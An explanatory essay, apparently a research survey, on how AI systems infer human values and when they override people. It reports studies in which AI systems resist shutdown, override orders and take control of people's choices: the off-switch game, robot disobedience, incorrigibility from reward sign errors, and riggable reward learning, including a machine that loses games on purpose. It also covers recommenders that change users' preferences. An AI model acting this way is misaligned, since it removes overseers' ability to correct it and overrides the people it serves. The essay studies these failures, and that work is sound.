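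Gigerenzer's best-known example is the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky analysed the shooting of 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots from a distance at which they were expected to score about half the time. The players did only slightly better after three hits than after three misses, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, and most academics agreed for the next three decades. An AI system that accepted this conclusion would treat a coach's instruction to pass to the hot player as superstition.

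Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a flaw in the comparison. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times, writes down every flip that comes straight after a head, and works out what share of those flips are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
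| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average share of heads in the six sequences with something written down is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips written down are heads. The average is below one half because each sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two of the four heads but counts no more than HTH, which contributes one tail.

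The 1985 analysis calculated a percentage for each player and averaged across players, so it had the same problem. A steady player who makes half of 100 shots should appear to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The real players did about 3 points better after three hits. After correcting for each player's number of shots and success rate, Miller and Sanjurjo put the average advantage at 13 points. The gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) was 12 points in the 2015–16 season.

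This supports part of Gigerenzer's charge, since experts did declare a common belief to be an illusion based on a faulty test. But it doesn't prove that fans and coaches were right. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) re-examined the 1985 data and found that the evidence against randomness came from just one of the 26 players, who at one point missed 15 out of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. They consider the available shooting experiments too small to measure streaks reliably, and it is still unclear whether people overestimate the strength of the hot hand.

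Real games are even harder to interpret, partly because defenders pay more attention to a player who is scoring. The 1985 researchers found that professionals shot worse after a run of hits, but Miller and Sanjurjo point out that this drop disappeared in later studies that even partly controlled for the defence and shot position. Everyone on the court can see these factors, but a list of hits and misses leaves them out. *The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* (2020) found no hot hand across the league as a whole in two more recent seasons, but it did find strong evidence of one in some individual players. A coach who knows the players may have good reason to trust one streak and ignore another.

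### A value that experts did not share

The hot hand is a belief about facts, and better data can show whether it is true. But some preferences get dismissed because the observer disapproves of what the person wants. The recognised experts on the human mind did this in 1952, when the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual.

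Part of their mistake was factual, because psychiatrists mostly saw gay people as patients. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 straight men who were not in treatment. Experts who examined the men's personality tests without knowing who was who could not tell the two groups apart, and rated them as equally well adjusted. The association's board removed the diagnosis in 1973, and 58% of the members who voted in a referendum the next year upheld its decision.

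Better information could show that gay people were not generally unwell, but no test result could have shown that loving someone of the same sex was an error. On Bernheim's account, this is a direct judgement, which concerns something a person cares about for its own sake. An analyst may disagree with such a judgement, but Bernheim finds no objective basis for declaring the analyst's view superior. He acknowledges that deference to people's choices has critics, and mentions sadism as a case where someone might argue against it. But the objection to sadism is mainly about harm to other people, and does not depend on the sadist being mistaken about what they enjoy.

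Asking gay people what they wanted would not always have exposed the mistake. Some disliked their desires and asked doctors to remove them, much as smokers ask for help to quit. Under Armstrong's definitions, a tendency that a person disowns and cannot correct is a "known prejudice", so a system using those definitions would have made the psychiatrists' mistake. To avoid it, the system would have needed to consider why people disowned desires that society punished them for having.

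## What happens when a system overrides a preference it has dismissed?

A music app that has dismissed someone's taste for sad songs can do little more than stop recommending them. A system with more control can stop a person from acting on a preference, for example by locking an app, or manipulate them into acting differently.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a definition of overriding a person's reward function. Their scheme can describe this because a policy covers what a person would do in every situation, including after manipulation or coercion. If a misleading advertisement gets someone to buy a product they don't value, for example, the purchase causes regret. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system's action overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret:

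Regret(a, R) = max V(b, R) − V(a, R)

V(a, R) is how well the person does, according to their reward function R, after the system takes action a. The maximum is over every action b the system could have taken.

A system that applies this definition has to use its own estimate of R. Suppose late videos are worth 5 to a viewer and sleep is worth 2, but the system has inferred the reverse. Locking the app overrides the viewer because it leaves them with 2 instead of 5. But by the system's estimate, locking the app causes no regret, while leaving it open causes a regret of 3 because the viewer would keep watching. The system would therefore conclude that leaving the app open overrides the viewer.

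Because the definition has no neutral starting point, it has this consequence even when the system is right about R. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system also counts as overriding a person if it doesn't help them become perfectly rational. They acknowledge that the formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

### Why taking control pays

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a machine can leave a person to follow their own policy, or replace it with one that perfectly maximises a reward function the machine chooses. Consider a viewer who values sleep at 5 and videos at 2 but stays up watching videos on 80 nights in 100. Left alone, the viewer gets an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 a night. A machine that took over the viewer's behaviour could raise this to 5 by making them sleep every night. The same is true of anyone who falls short of their own best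 policy, so a machine designed only to maximise an irrational person's reward will score higher by taking control from them.

A machine may override the preferences of even a perfectly rational person. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the theory that whatever people pursue after an override is what they really value. Left alone, the person would score 0.5 by their original values. The machine could instead make them pursue something so easy that they would score 1 at it. If they would then score V by their original values, the expected score is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × V, which exceeds 0.5 if V is above about 0.495. The override therefore raises the expected score if it reduces the person's original 0.5 by less than about 1%. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a low probability.

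No existing machine can replace someone's behaviour so completely, but a weaker system could act on the same incentive by more ordinary means.

### The off switch

One protection against an override is the ability to switch the system off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is designed to maximise a person's utility but is unsure how much a planned action is worth to them. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and let the person either allow the action or switch the robot off.

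Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2 when e exceeds 0.4. The last column of the table shows what the robot should conclude if it waits and the person objects.

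| Estimated error rate (e) | Value of waiting | Best choice | Chance the action is good, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Wait | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5 | Wait | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3 | Wait | 39% |
| 0.4 | 2 | Either | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Act at once | 60% |
| 0.8 | −2 | Act at once | 86% |

At an error rate of 0.5, an objection carries no information, so the chance that the action is good stays at 60%. Above 0.5, an objection makes the robot more confident that it should go ahead. Random slips alone would not produce a rate that high, but a system might estimate one for someone it believed to be biased about the matter.

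Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. Between these extremes, the best choice depends on both the robot's confidence and how rational it thinks the person is. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as in the example, the robot should wait only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that was 90% sure the action was good would stop waiting once it estimated the person's error rate at 10%.

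Overestimating a person's irrationality therefore weakens their ability to correct the system. If the person's true error rate is 0.1 but the robot estimates 0.45, it acts at once for an expected utility of 2, when waiting would have yielded an expected 5. A system that has dismissed a real value is likely to make this mistake, because it treats every choice that expresses the value as further evidence of poor judgement.

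The fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of noise, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The same level of noise that produces a 40% error rate when the stakes are 10 would produce a rate under 2% when they are 100, so the robot would be more likely to defer on important matters. A bias may not weaken as the stakes rise, so a system that attributed an objection to bias might ignore it even when the stakes were high.

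A system is sometimes right to have a low opinion of a person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the desired response to a shutdown request likewise depends on the circumstances. The danger is that a system will treat an adult with unusual priorities as if they had the toddler's limited reasoning.

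A robot that is less sure of itself has more reason to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The game also leaves out other ways to learn what the person wants, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which a system that infers preferences will accept shutdown. One demanding condition is that the person never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better for them, so anyone who sometimes stops a useful system by mistake fails to meet it.

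### When disobedience helps

People also correct systems by giving them orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from someone who knows what they want but sometimes asks for the wrong thing. The robot learns the person's preferences from the orders and can disobey. Its "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward expected from following its own judgement instead of the order.

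If the robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of its evidence, this advantage is never negative. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it eventually obeys only the orders that serve the person best. The eventual advantage is larger when the person is less rational, but it takes longer to appear because each order gives less evidence of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result on taking control the darker side of this argument.

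The advantage of letting a robot override orders can disappear when its model leaves out something the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues simulated this by removing features from the model, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually reached the full advantage.

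A robot that ignores a feature a person cares about will be unable to explain some of that person's requests. Suppose it rates three walks only on exercise and scenery. The first walk scores −1 on both, the second 0 on both, and the third 1 on both. However the robot weighs exercise against scenery, the second walk never beats both of the others. If the person asks for the second walk because a friend lives on the way, the robot can only treat the request as a mistake.

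These results favour giving a system too many features rather than too few. But Armstrong's rocket example suggests that a system with too many features mistakes biases for preferences. Milli and colleagues' simulations could not show this problem, because their simulated people made only random mistakes. If people had a systematic bias, an extra feature might end up representing it.

One type of robot in the study was unaffected by wrong assumptions about how often people make mistakes. It has no prior expectations about what people want, and infers whichever preferences make the person's past orders most probable. As in the bedtime calculation, assuming a more error-prone person only scales up the inferred preferences, so the best action stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot has prior expectations, and it relies on them more, and on the person's orders less, when it assumes the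 person is more error-prone.

The robot without prior expectations can also test whether its model is missing features. If it has only one order as evidence, it should almost always follow that order, unless nothing in its model could justify it. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model could justify each one separately. If too many orders failed this check, the robot kept obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

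*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that Milli and colleagues' test cannot detect every fault. The paper analyses robots with a sign error in their representation of the reward, some of which have an incentive to ignore a shutdown command or prevent it. The test depends on the rest of the robot's model working properly, and a programming error could damage that too. A robot protected against only some kinds of error may still resist correction when another kind occurs.

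### How people treat one another's choices

People also override choices they consider mistaken. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) let 303 participants in Cologne remove any of the options other people could choose from, as long as they left at least one. In one round, the options were €15 in six months, €3 today plus €10 in six months, or €5 today plus €1 in six months.

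The design excluded several other motives. The Choice Architects' pay did not depend on what they removed, and they could advise against an option instead of removing it. The people affected ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the available option they had ranked highest. Removing an option therefore could not spare them any effort or temptation.

In the main rounds, Choice Architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle option 11.6% and the most patient option 5.1%. About 45% of Choice Architects consistently set a minimum level of patience, and 38.3% never removed anything. In 65% of the rounds where they removed something, they said the smaller set was better for the other person, and one explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself".

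Removing impatient options might be a reasonable way to counteract present bias. If that was the Choice Architects' aim, they should have restricted others less when every payment was delayed by a week, because no option then offered money immediately. They restricted others at least as much, even though they chose more patiently for themselves when payments were delayed and expected others to do the same. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the Choice Architects disapproved of impatience in general and were not trying to correct present bias.

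The Choice Architects took some account of what others wanted. They imposed more patience on people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than on people who were impatient and happy about it. When they knew less, they relied on their own ideals, and the more patient ones imposed more patience on others. They also overestimated how similar others' choices would be to their own. As a result, patient and impatient Choice Architects expected their restrictions to affect others about equally often, even though the patient ones set stricter limits.

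The sums were small, and giving up €15 later for €6 in total looks like a mistake for most people. But participants who restricted others more in the laboratory also tended to support paternalistic policies in a neighbouring country, and lighter drinkers were more in favour of higher alcohol taxes there. An AI system that learned from people like these when to intervene might learn to enforce their ideals.

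### Assistants and unusual values

A chatbot usually cannot remove someone's options, but it can try to talk them out of a preference. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 language models support people's ability to shape their own futures. They used 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours and had another AI model mark the answers.

The value manipulation test measures something close to the second error. The simulated user has an unconventional value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and faces a decision where that value conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. The average score was 42.1%.

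In a separate test, users ask the model to make an important life decision for them and say they will act on its answer. A model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. The average score was 39.2%, and a typical answer expressed some hesitation but then recommended a course of action.

| Developer | Avoids value manipulation | Leaves important decisions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25.1% | 59.5% |
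| Meta | 56.2% | 30.3% |
| xAI | 52.0% | 17.8% |

Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user but the least likely to accept an unusual value. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that following instructions helps a model on the first test, while the second requires it to resist the user's request. A developer could therefore improve one score while worsening the other.

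A model can score low on value manipulation without having dismissed a real value. Someone who says they would give up money for a palindrome may be joking, and a friend might also question it. The decision test has a similar problem, because a person who asks someone else to decide is also expressing a preference, and a model that refuses overrides it. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that relying on a brief exchange for such a decision could make the user less the source of their own actions.

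The tests used single exchanges in English. The newest models tested were from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 generation, so the scores may not describe later assistants. The AI judge's scores agreed moderately well with the average scores from 468 people, but those people often disagreed with one another.

Some people don't want AI to steer them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers to an open-ended survey question about how an AI model should behave. The respondents were English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. About 18% opposed what the researchers called "influential" AI, and fewer than 1% favoured it. Some wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human".

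The 18% also includes people who objected to political or commercial bias, so fewer may have been concerned about their own freedom to decide. But the question did not mention influence, and people who did not raise it might still have opposed it if asked. Only 5% asked for an obedient AI. Some people may want an assistant that disagrees with them but leaves the final decision to them.

### Lost welfare and being overruled

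An override can leave a person worse off by their own values, and it can also take a decision away from them. Regret measures only the first harm. If a system locks a video app at midnight, a viewer who really wanted to keep watching is worse off. A viewer who wanted to sleep loses nothing by their own values, but the system has still made the decision for them.

Some philosophers hold that the second harm matters independently. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), treats people's authority over their own lives as taking precedence even over their own good. John Stuart Mill also opposed forcing people to do things for their own good, but he argued largely from the effects on human wellbeing. Someone who thinks only welfare matters can still count the distress of being overruled, but would see nothing wrong with an override that left the person better off overall.

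Many participants in Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment seem to have given some weight to autonomy itself. Those who never removed an option advised against the impatient options about as often as those who did, and they chose similarly when they had to choose for someone else. Their views about which option was better therefore do not explain why they refused to restrict anyone. One wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion". These participants may also have worried that they knew too little about the other person.

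Giving the second harm a weight would change when a system should defer. In the off-switch example, suppose that being overruled harms the person by 2, whatever the action is worth to them. If the robot acts at once, it overrules the person whenever they would have objected, which has probability 0.4 + 0.2e. Acting at once is then worth 2 − 2 × (0.4 + 0.2e) = 1.2 − 0.4e. Waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so acting at once is better only when e is above 0.5, instead of 0.4. A larger harm would raise the threshold further, and under an absolute right not to be overruled, no value of e would justify acting at once.

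A designer could add the wish to decide for oneself to the reward function that the system infers. But the system might dismiss that wish as a bias too, for example when someone turns down good help because they want to do something themselves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps acceptance of correction separate from the system's other goals, and proves that a small set of separate utilities is enough to guarantee that acceptance in an adapted version of the off-switch game.

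## Is it worse for a powerful optimiser to lose a real value or to add a false one?

A powerful optimiser is a system with enough options and resources to push its objective far beyond ordinary human conditions. A video feed can keep someone up all night, but work, friends and other commitments limit the damage. A system that ran much of an economy would face fewer limits. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons to expect flawed objectives to do more harm as AI improves. People will use more capable systems where more is at stake, and those systems will be better at exploiting any gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

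When Armstrong designed a method for combining a person's many partial preferences into one reward function, he chose to keep people's quirks and even some of their biases, because he feared losing a valid preference more than treating a bias as a preference. He argued that human value is fragile, so losing one part of it may ruin the rest, and that satisfying quirks takes few resources. Each reason holds only under some conditions.

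### Why quirks might be cheap

Armstrong compares a bias in a reward function to a clumsy government rule. If a government fixes the price of bread and does nothing else, bakers will make smaller loaves and more cake, and people will end up with a slightly worse mix of the two. The harm becomes large only if the government keeps responding, by regulating the size of loaves, then their quality, then cake. Armstrong expects most biases to resemble the single rule. They are less coherent than ordinary preferences, so they should be easier to work around, and they have to compete with those preferences for weight in the reward function.

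He thinks large organisations already work around people's quirks. Many people hate weighing one life against another, yet health services do it constantly, through procedures that spare individuals the pain of deciding.

Fear of terrorism is a harder case, because Armstrong accepts that it does a lot of harm today, though he attributes part of that harm to inefficient government. An AI that aimed to keep people alive while respecting their fear could stage cheap, spectacular security measures to make them feel safer, and prioritise terrorism over other causes of death as little as possible. It might also calm the public's reaction to attacks, which would remove much of the attacks' impact. A more powerful system would have more such strategies, so Armstrong expects quirks to become relatively easier to satisfy as AI improves.

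One reader found the bread example worrying because a system that can work around biases might also work around real preferences. The reply was that the system would still satisfy those preferences, since it should prevent deaths from terrorism and from everything else. That is reassuring only if the system has understood the preference. A display designed to soothe people would not give someone what they want if they want the authorities to take attacks seriously.

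Another reader imagined someone who wants something sweet but mistakenly asks for a cucumber. A system that treats the mistake as a real preference would deliver a cucumber. The reply was that a quirk is more like wanting something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon. A shop could then stock only sweet things and close for that hour. The cucumber replaces everything the person wanted, while the closed hour removes only a small part of it.

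Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig give the argument some support in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, where they find little evidence that inconsistent choices do people much harm. But the people in such research were not dealing with a powerful system that supplied more of whatever their inconsistent choices seemed to show they wanted.

Some biases are also too systematic to resemble a single rule. Present bias can affect any choice whose costs and rewards come at different times. A system that kept learning from behaviour would find it again in each new setting, much as the persistent government extends its controls from bread to cake. Armstrong calls his argument reasoning by weak analogy.

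### Why a missing value might be ruinous

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that human value has many dimensions and that losing even one could leave the future almost worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire to avoid doing the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, could spend eternity feeling that it had learned something. A third mind might make real discoveries but not value conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

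Yudkowsky does not expect such a mind to notice the problem and repair itself. Humans evolved a taste for novelty, but most possible optimisers would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be.

*No Easy Eutopia*, a more recent essay from Forethought, reaches a related conclusion without assuming an obvious disaster. It argues that the future could fall far short of what humanity could have achieved even if there were abundance and everyone alive today got most of what they wanted for themselves.

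Critics of the fragility argument point out that its examples involve someone writing down a list of values and forgetting one. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a system trained on many pictures of faces would rarely leave them out. A system that learned values from data might likewise make smaller mistakes than those in Yudkowsky's examples.

The usual reply is that a learned concept can work well on ordinary cases and fail on extreme ones. For example, adjusting an image to excite an image-recognition network as strongly as possible can produce a noisy pattern that people don't recognise as anything. A powerful optimiser would search for extreme cases of whatever it had learned to value. But a system that optimised less intensely, or that people could keep correcting, might behave acceptably with the same flawed values.

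### The theorem on omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of the fragility claim. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one attribute means reducing another. A machine keeps optimising the world for an objective that covers only some of the attributes.

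If the world eventually settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the result is as bad as one cares to name. For any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete objective eventually takes people below it. This holds whichever attributes the objective leaves out, provided that two conditions are met:

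- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one missing attribute can fall low enough to do that much harm.

Diminishing returns are the main way to satisfy the first condition. The condition holds if utility and resource costs are both sums over the attributes, if the extra utility from a given amount of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and if the cost of a further unit never becomes negligible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without it.

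Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that counts only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. The platform starts with high diversity and wellbeing, and as the system optimises, utility first rises and then falls below its starting level. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

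The theorem supports Armstrong's fear of losing a value, but it does not show that losing a real value is worse than adding a false one. Every attribute in the model is something people want, so the model cannot represent a false value. The theorem also describes only the end result of unlimited optimisation, and a machine might do a lot of good before reaching it.

### Four goods and a false one

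A small invented example, which does not come from any of these works, allows a direct comparison. Someone has a budget B to divide among four goods, which could be health, friendship, learning and leisure. Each good costs 1 per unit and has a floor of 1, the least the person can have. Their true utility is

U = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃ + ln x₄

where ln is the natural logarithm and x₁ to x₄ are the amounts of each good. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, because doubling a good always adds the same 0.69, whether the person had 10 units or 1,000.

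With a budget of 100, the best plan is to buy 25 of each good, for a utility of 4 ln 25 ≈ 12.9. A system that drops one good from its objective leaves that good at its floor of 1, where it contributes ln 1 = 0. It divides the other 99 equally among the remaining three, for a utility of 3 ln 33 ≈ 10.5, a loss of about 2.4.

Now suppose the system keeps all four goods but adds a false one, also with a logarithmic value. It splits the budget five ways and buys 20 of each. The person's true utility is 4 ln 20 ≈ 12.0, a loss of 0.9. The false good takes a fifth of any budget, so the loss stays at 4 ln(5/4) ≈ 0.9.

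The result changes if the false good has no diminishing returns. Suppose the system counts each unit of it as worth 0.1, however many there are. When there are x units of a real good, one more adds about 1/x to utility, which falls to 0.1 when x reaches 10. The system therefore buys 10 units of each real good and spends the rest on the false one. The table also includes a quirk that one unit satisfies completely, like the shop's closed hour.

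| Mistake in the objective | Loss at a budget of 100 | Loss at a budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a real good | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Adds a false good that one unit satisfies | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Adds a false good with a logarithmic value | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Adds a false good worth 0.1 per unit | 3.7 | 22.1 |

Which error is worse depends on whether the false value saturates, meaning that more of it eventually adds little. If it saturates, Armstrong is right that losing a real value is worse, and a bigger budget strengthens his case. If it doesn't saturate, adding the false value is worse, and a bigger budget increases the harm.

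These losses are regrets, so a growing loss does not always mean the person is getting worse off. If the system has dropped a good, raising the budget from 100 to 10,000 still raises the person's true utility from 10.5 to 24.3, because they get more of the other three goods. If the system has instead added a false good that it counts as worth 0.1 per unit, their true utility stays at 4 ln 10 ≈ 9.2, because all of the extra budget goes on the false good.

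This false good would also be easy to miss in a trial that used only small budgets. Up to a budget of 40, the system buys none of it and the mistake does no harm. Above about 66, the mistake does more harm than dropping a real good.

The harm also depends on how low the dropped good can fall. If it could fall to 0.001 instead of 1, it would contribute ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9, and the person's utility at a budget of 100 would be 3.6 instead of 10.5. This illustrates Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second condition. Losing a real value is especially dangerous if having almost none of it is terrible, as with food or safety.

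A simple inequality covers both errors. Let u be the person's true utility and q the false value that the system adds to it. Let x\* be the best option by u, and x′ the option the system chooses. Since the system preferred x′,

u(x′) + q(x′) ≥ u(x\*) + q(x\*)

and so

u(x\*) − u(x′) ≤ q(x′) − q(x\*)

The left-hand side is the loss, and it can't exceed the range of q, which is the difference between the most and the least that the false value can contribute. The same argument works for a dropped value, with its range in place of q's. So neither error is inherently worse. The possible harm depends on how much the misread item can contribute at the extremes the system can reach. If a quirk's contribution is always small, mistaking it for a value can do only a little harm, however powerful the system is.

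### Does a false value saturate?

Some false values have a natural limit, such as a fear that one visible precaution would calm. Addiction may have no such limit, because in Becker and Murphy's model, a system that supplied cigarettes would make further cigarettes more desirable.

Ordinary behaviour may not show whether a value saturates. A person who has only had small amounts of something reveals little about how they would respond to a thousand times as much, so a system has to extrapolate. If it assumes that value keeps rising in proportion to the amount when it actually levels off, even a weak bias mistaken for a value can come to dominate its plans.

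Diminishing returns are also one of Armstrong's later conditions for trusting a system that is unsure what people value. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that can stand in a left-hand or a right-hand square. It puts a 50.1% probability on the theory that each turn on the left is worth 1, and 49.9% on the theory that each turn on the right is worth 1. It goes left and stays there for ever because of that difference of 0.2 percentage points. If the value of further turns in the same square shrinks even very slowly, the best plan is to keep returning to both squares.

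Armstrong adds that an optimiser tends to put its effort into whichever candidate value is easiest to satisfy. Raising a number that is supposed to measure flourishing is much easier than giving people flourishing lives, so a system that gave weight to both would spend most of its effort on the number. A system that considers many candidates is likely to find some that are very easy to satisfy and not too improbable. Putting all the candidates on a common scale removes this problem, although every standard way of doing so introduces smaller distortions.

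El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a more general version of the condition. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimise for it. They write the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

They then ask whether M is still correlated with G among the options with the highest scores. If G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the correlation fades towards zero extremely slowly. If ξ follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, and has a heavier tail than G, the correlation at the top becomes negative, so choosing options with still higher scores makes things worse.

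They estimate that with such heavy tails, selecting more narrowly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between M and G. Even for a measure with a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A powerful optimiser might be far more selective than that, choosing one plan from billions.

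Either error can produce the discrepancy, because the optimiser gives too high a score to options that are full of a false value or that neglect a missing real one. In both cases, the danger comes from how much it can overrate them.

### When a false value attacks a real one

So far the false good has harmed the real ones only by using up money, but some false values directly oppose a real one. Suppose someone wants to be healthy but avoids medical tests out of fear. A system might correctly infer the wish for health but also infer a dislike of finding out about illness. If it then helps the person avoid tests, it works against their wish to be healthy.

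In the budget example, suppose the system counts all four goods but also infers a dislike of the fourth, exactly as strong as the person's real liking for it. The two cancel out, the fourth good drops to its floor, and the loss is 2.4 or 7.0, the same as if the system had left that good out. So a false value of this kind is no safer than a missing one. In practice the two errors often occur together, as in the bedtime calculation.

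Armstrong's left-and-right robot shows how such conflicts make mistakes more harmful. If a square between the left and right extremes is worth 0.7 by one theory and 0.5 by the other, the robot settles there, and a small error in its probabilities does little harm. But if each extreme is worth 1.5 by the theory that favours it and −0.1 by the other, the robot goes to the extreme favoured by the slightly likelier theory. If that theory is wrong, the robot makes the person worse off than if it had done nothing.

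### When the system creates the behaviour it learns from

Armstrong's case for tolerating quirks is strongest when people had those quirks before the system was deployed. A system that learns from people while influencing them can create new ones. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggested that phone use is partly a habit, so a feed that keeps someone up every night for a month may leave them in the habit of reaching for it at midnight. The system would then treat this habit as evidence of what the person had wanted all along.

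*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses machines that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child gets a reward of 10 for being a banker if that is the recommended career, but only 1 for being a doctor if that is. If both parents would give the same answer, the child cannot change it by choosing whom to ask. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", that choice determines the answer, and a child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother.

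Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process "riggable". A machine that learns this way may accept a sure loss on every reward function it is considering, just to steer the learning towards one that is easier to satisfy.

A machine can still manipulate a process that is fair on average. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a machine will play chess as white or black, and its goal should be for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal, so that it aims for the other side to win. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it aims to make win, so the process is not riggable. The machine reverses its goal anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

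*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to people whose preferences change. At first, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth +100. If a recommender adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of 0 after two steps and +100 after three. Over any longer period, the recommender maximises the total by converting him and keeping him converted.

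Bob's new preference is sincere, but judged by his original preferences, it is a false value that the recommender produced. We cannot tell from the mathematics alone that the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The numbers might also describe a student who dreads a subject and comes to love it.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, where a person can change once and never change back, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it raises the person's average satisfaction in the long run. But very short-sighted systems can cause harmful changes too. For example, clickbait attracts attention now but makes users distrust later recommendations, and only a system that plans further ahead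 would take that distrust into account.

They compared eight ways to define what a system should aim for when preferences can change:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction by the person's preferences at each moment | Often rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
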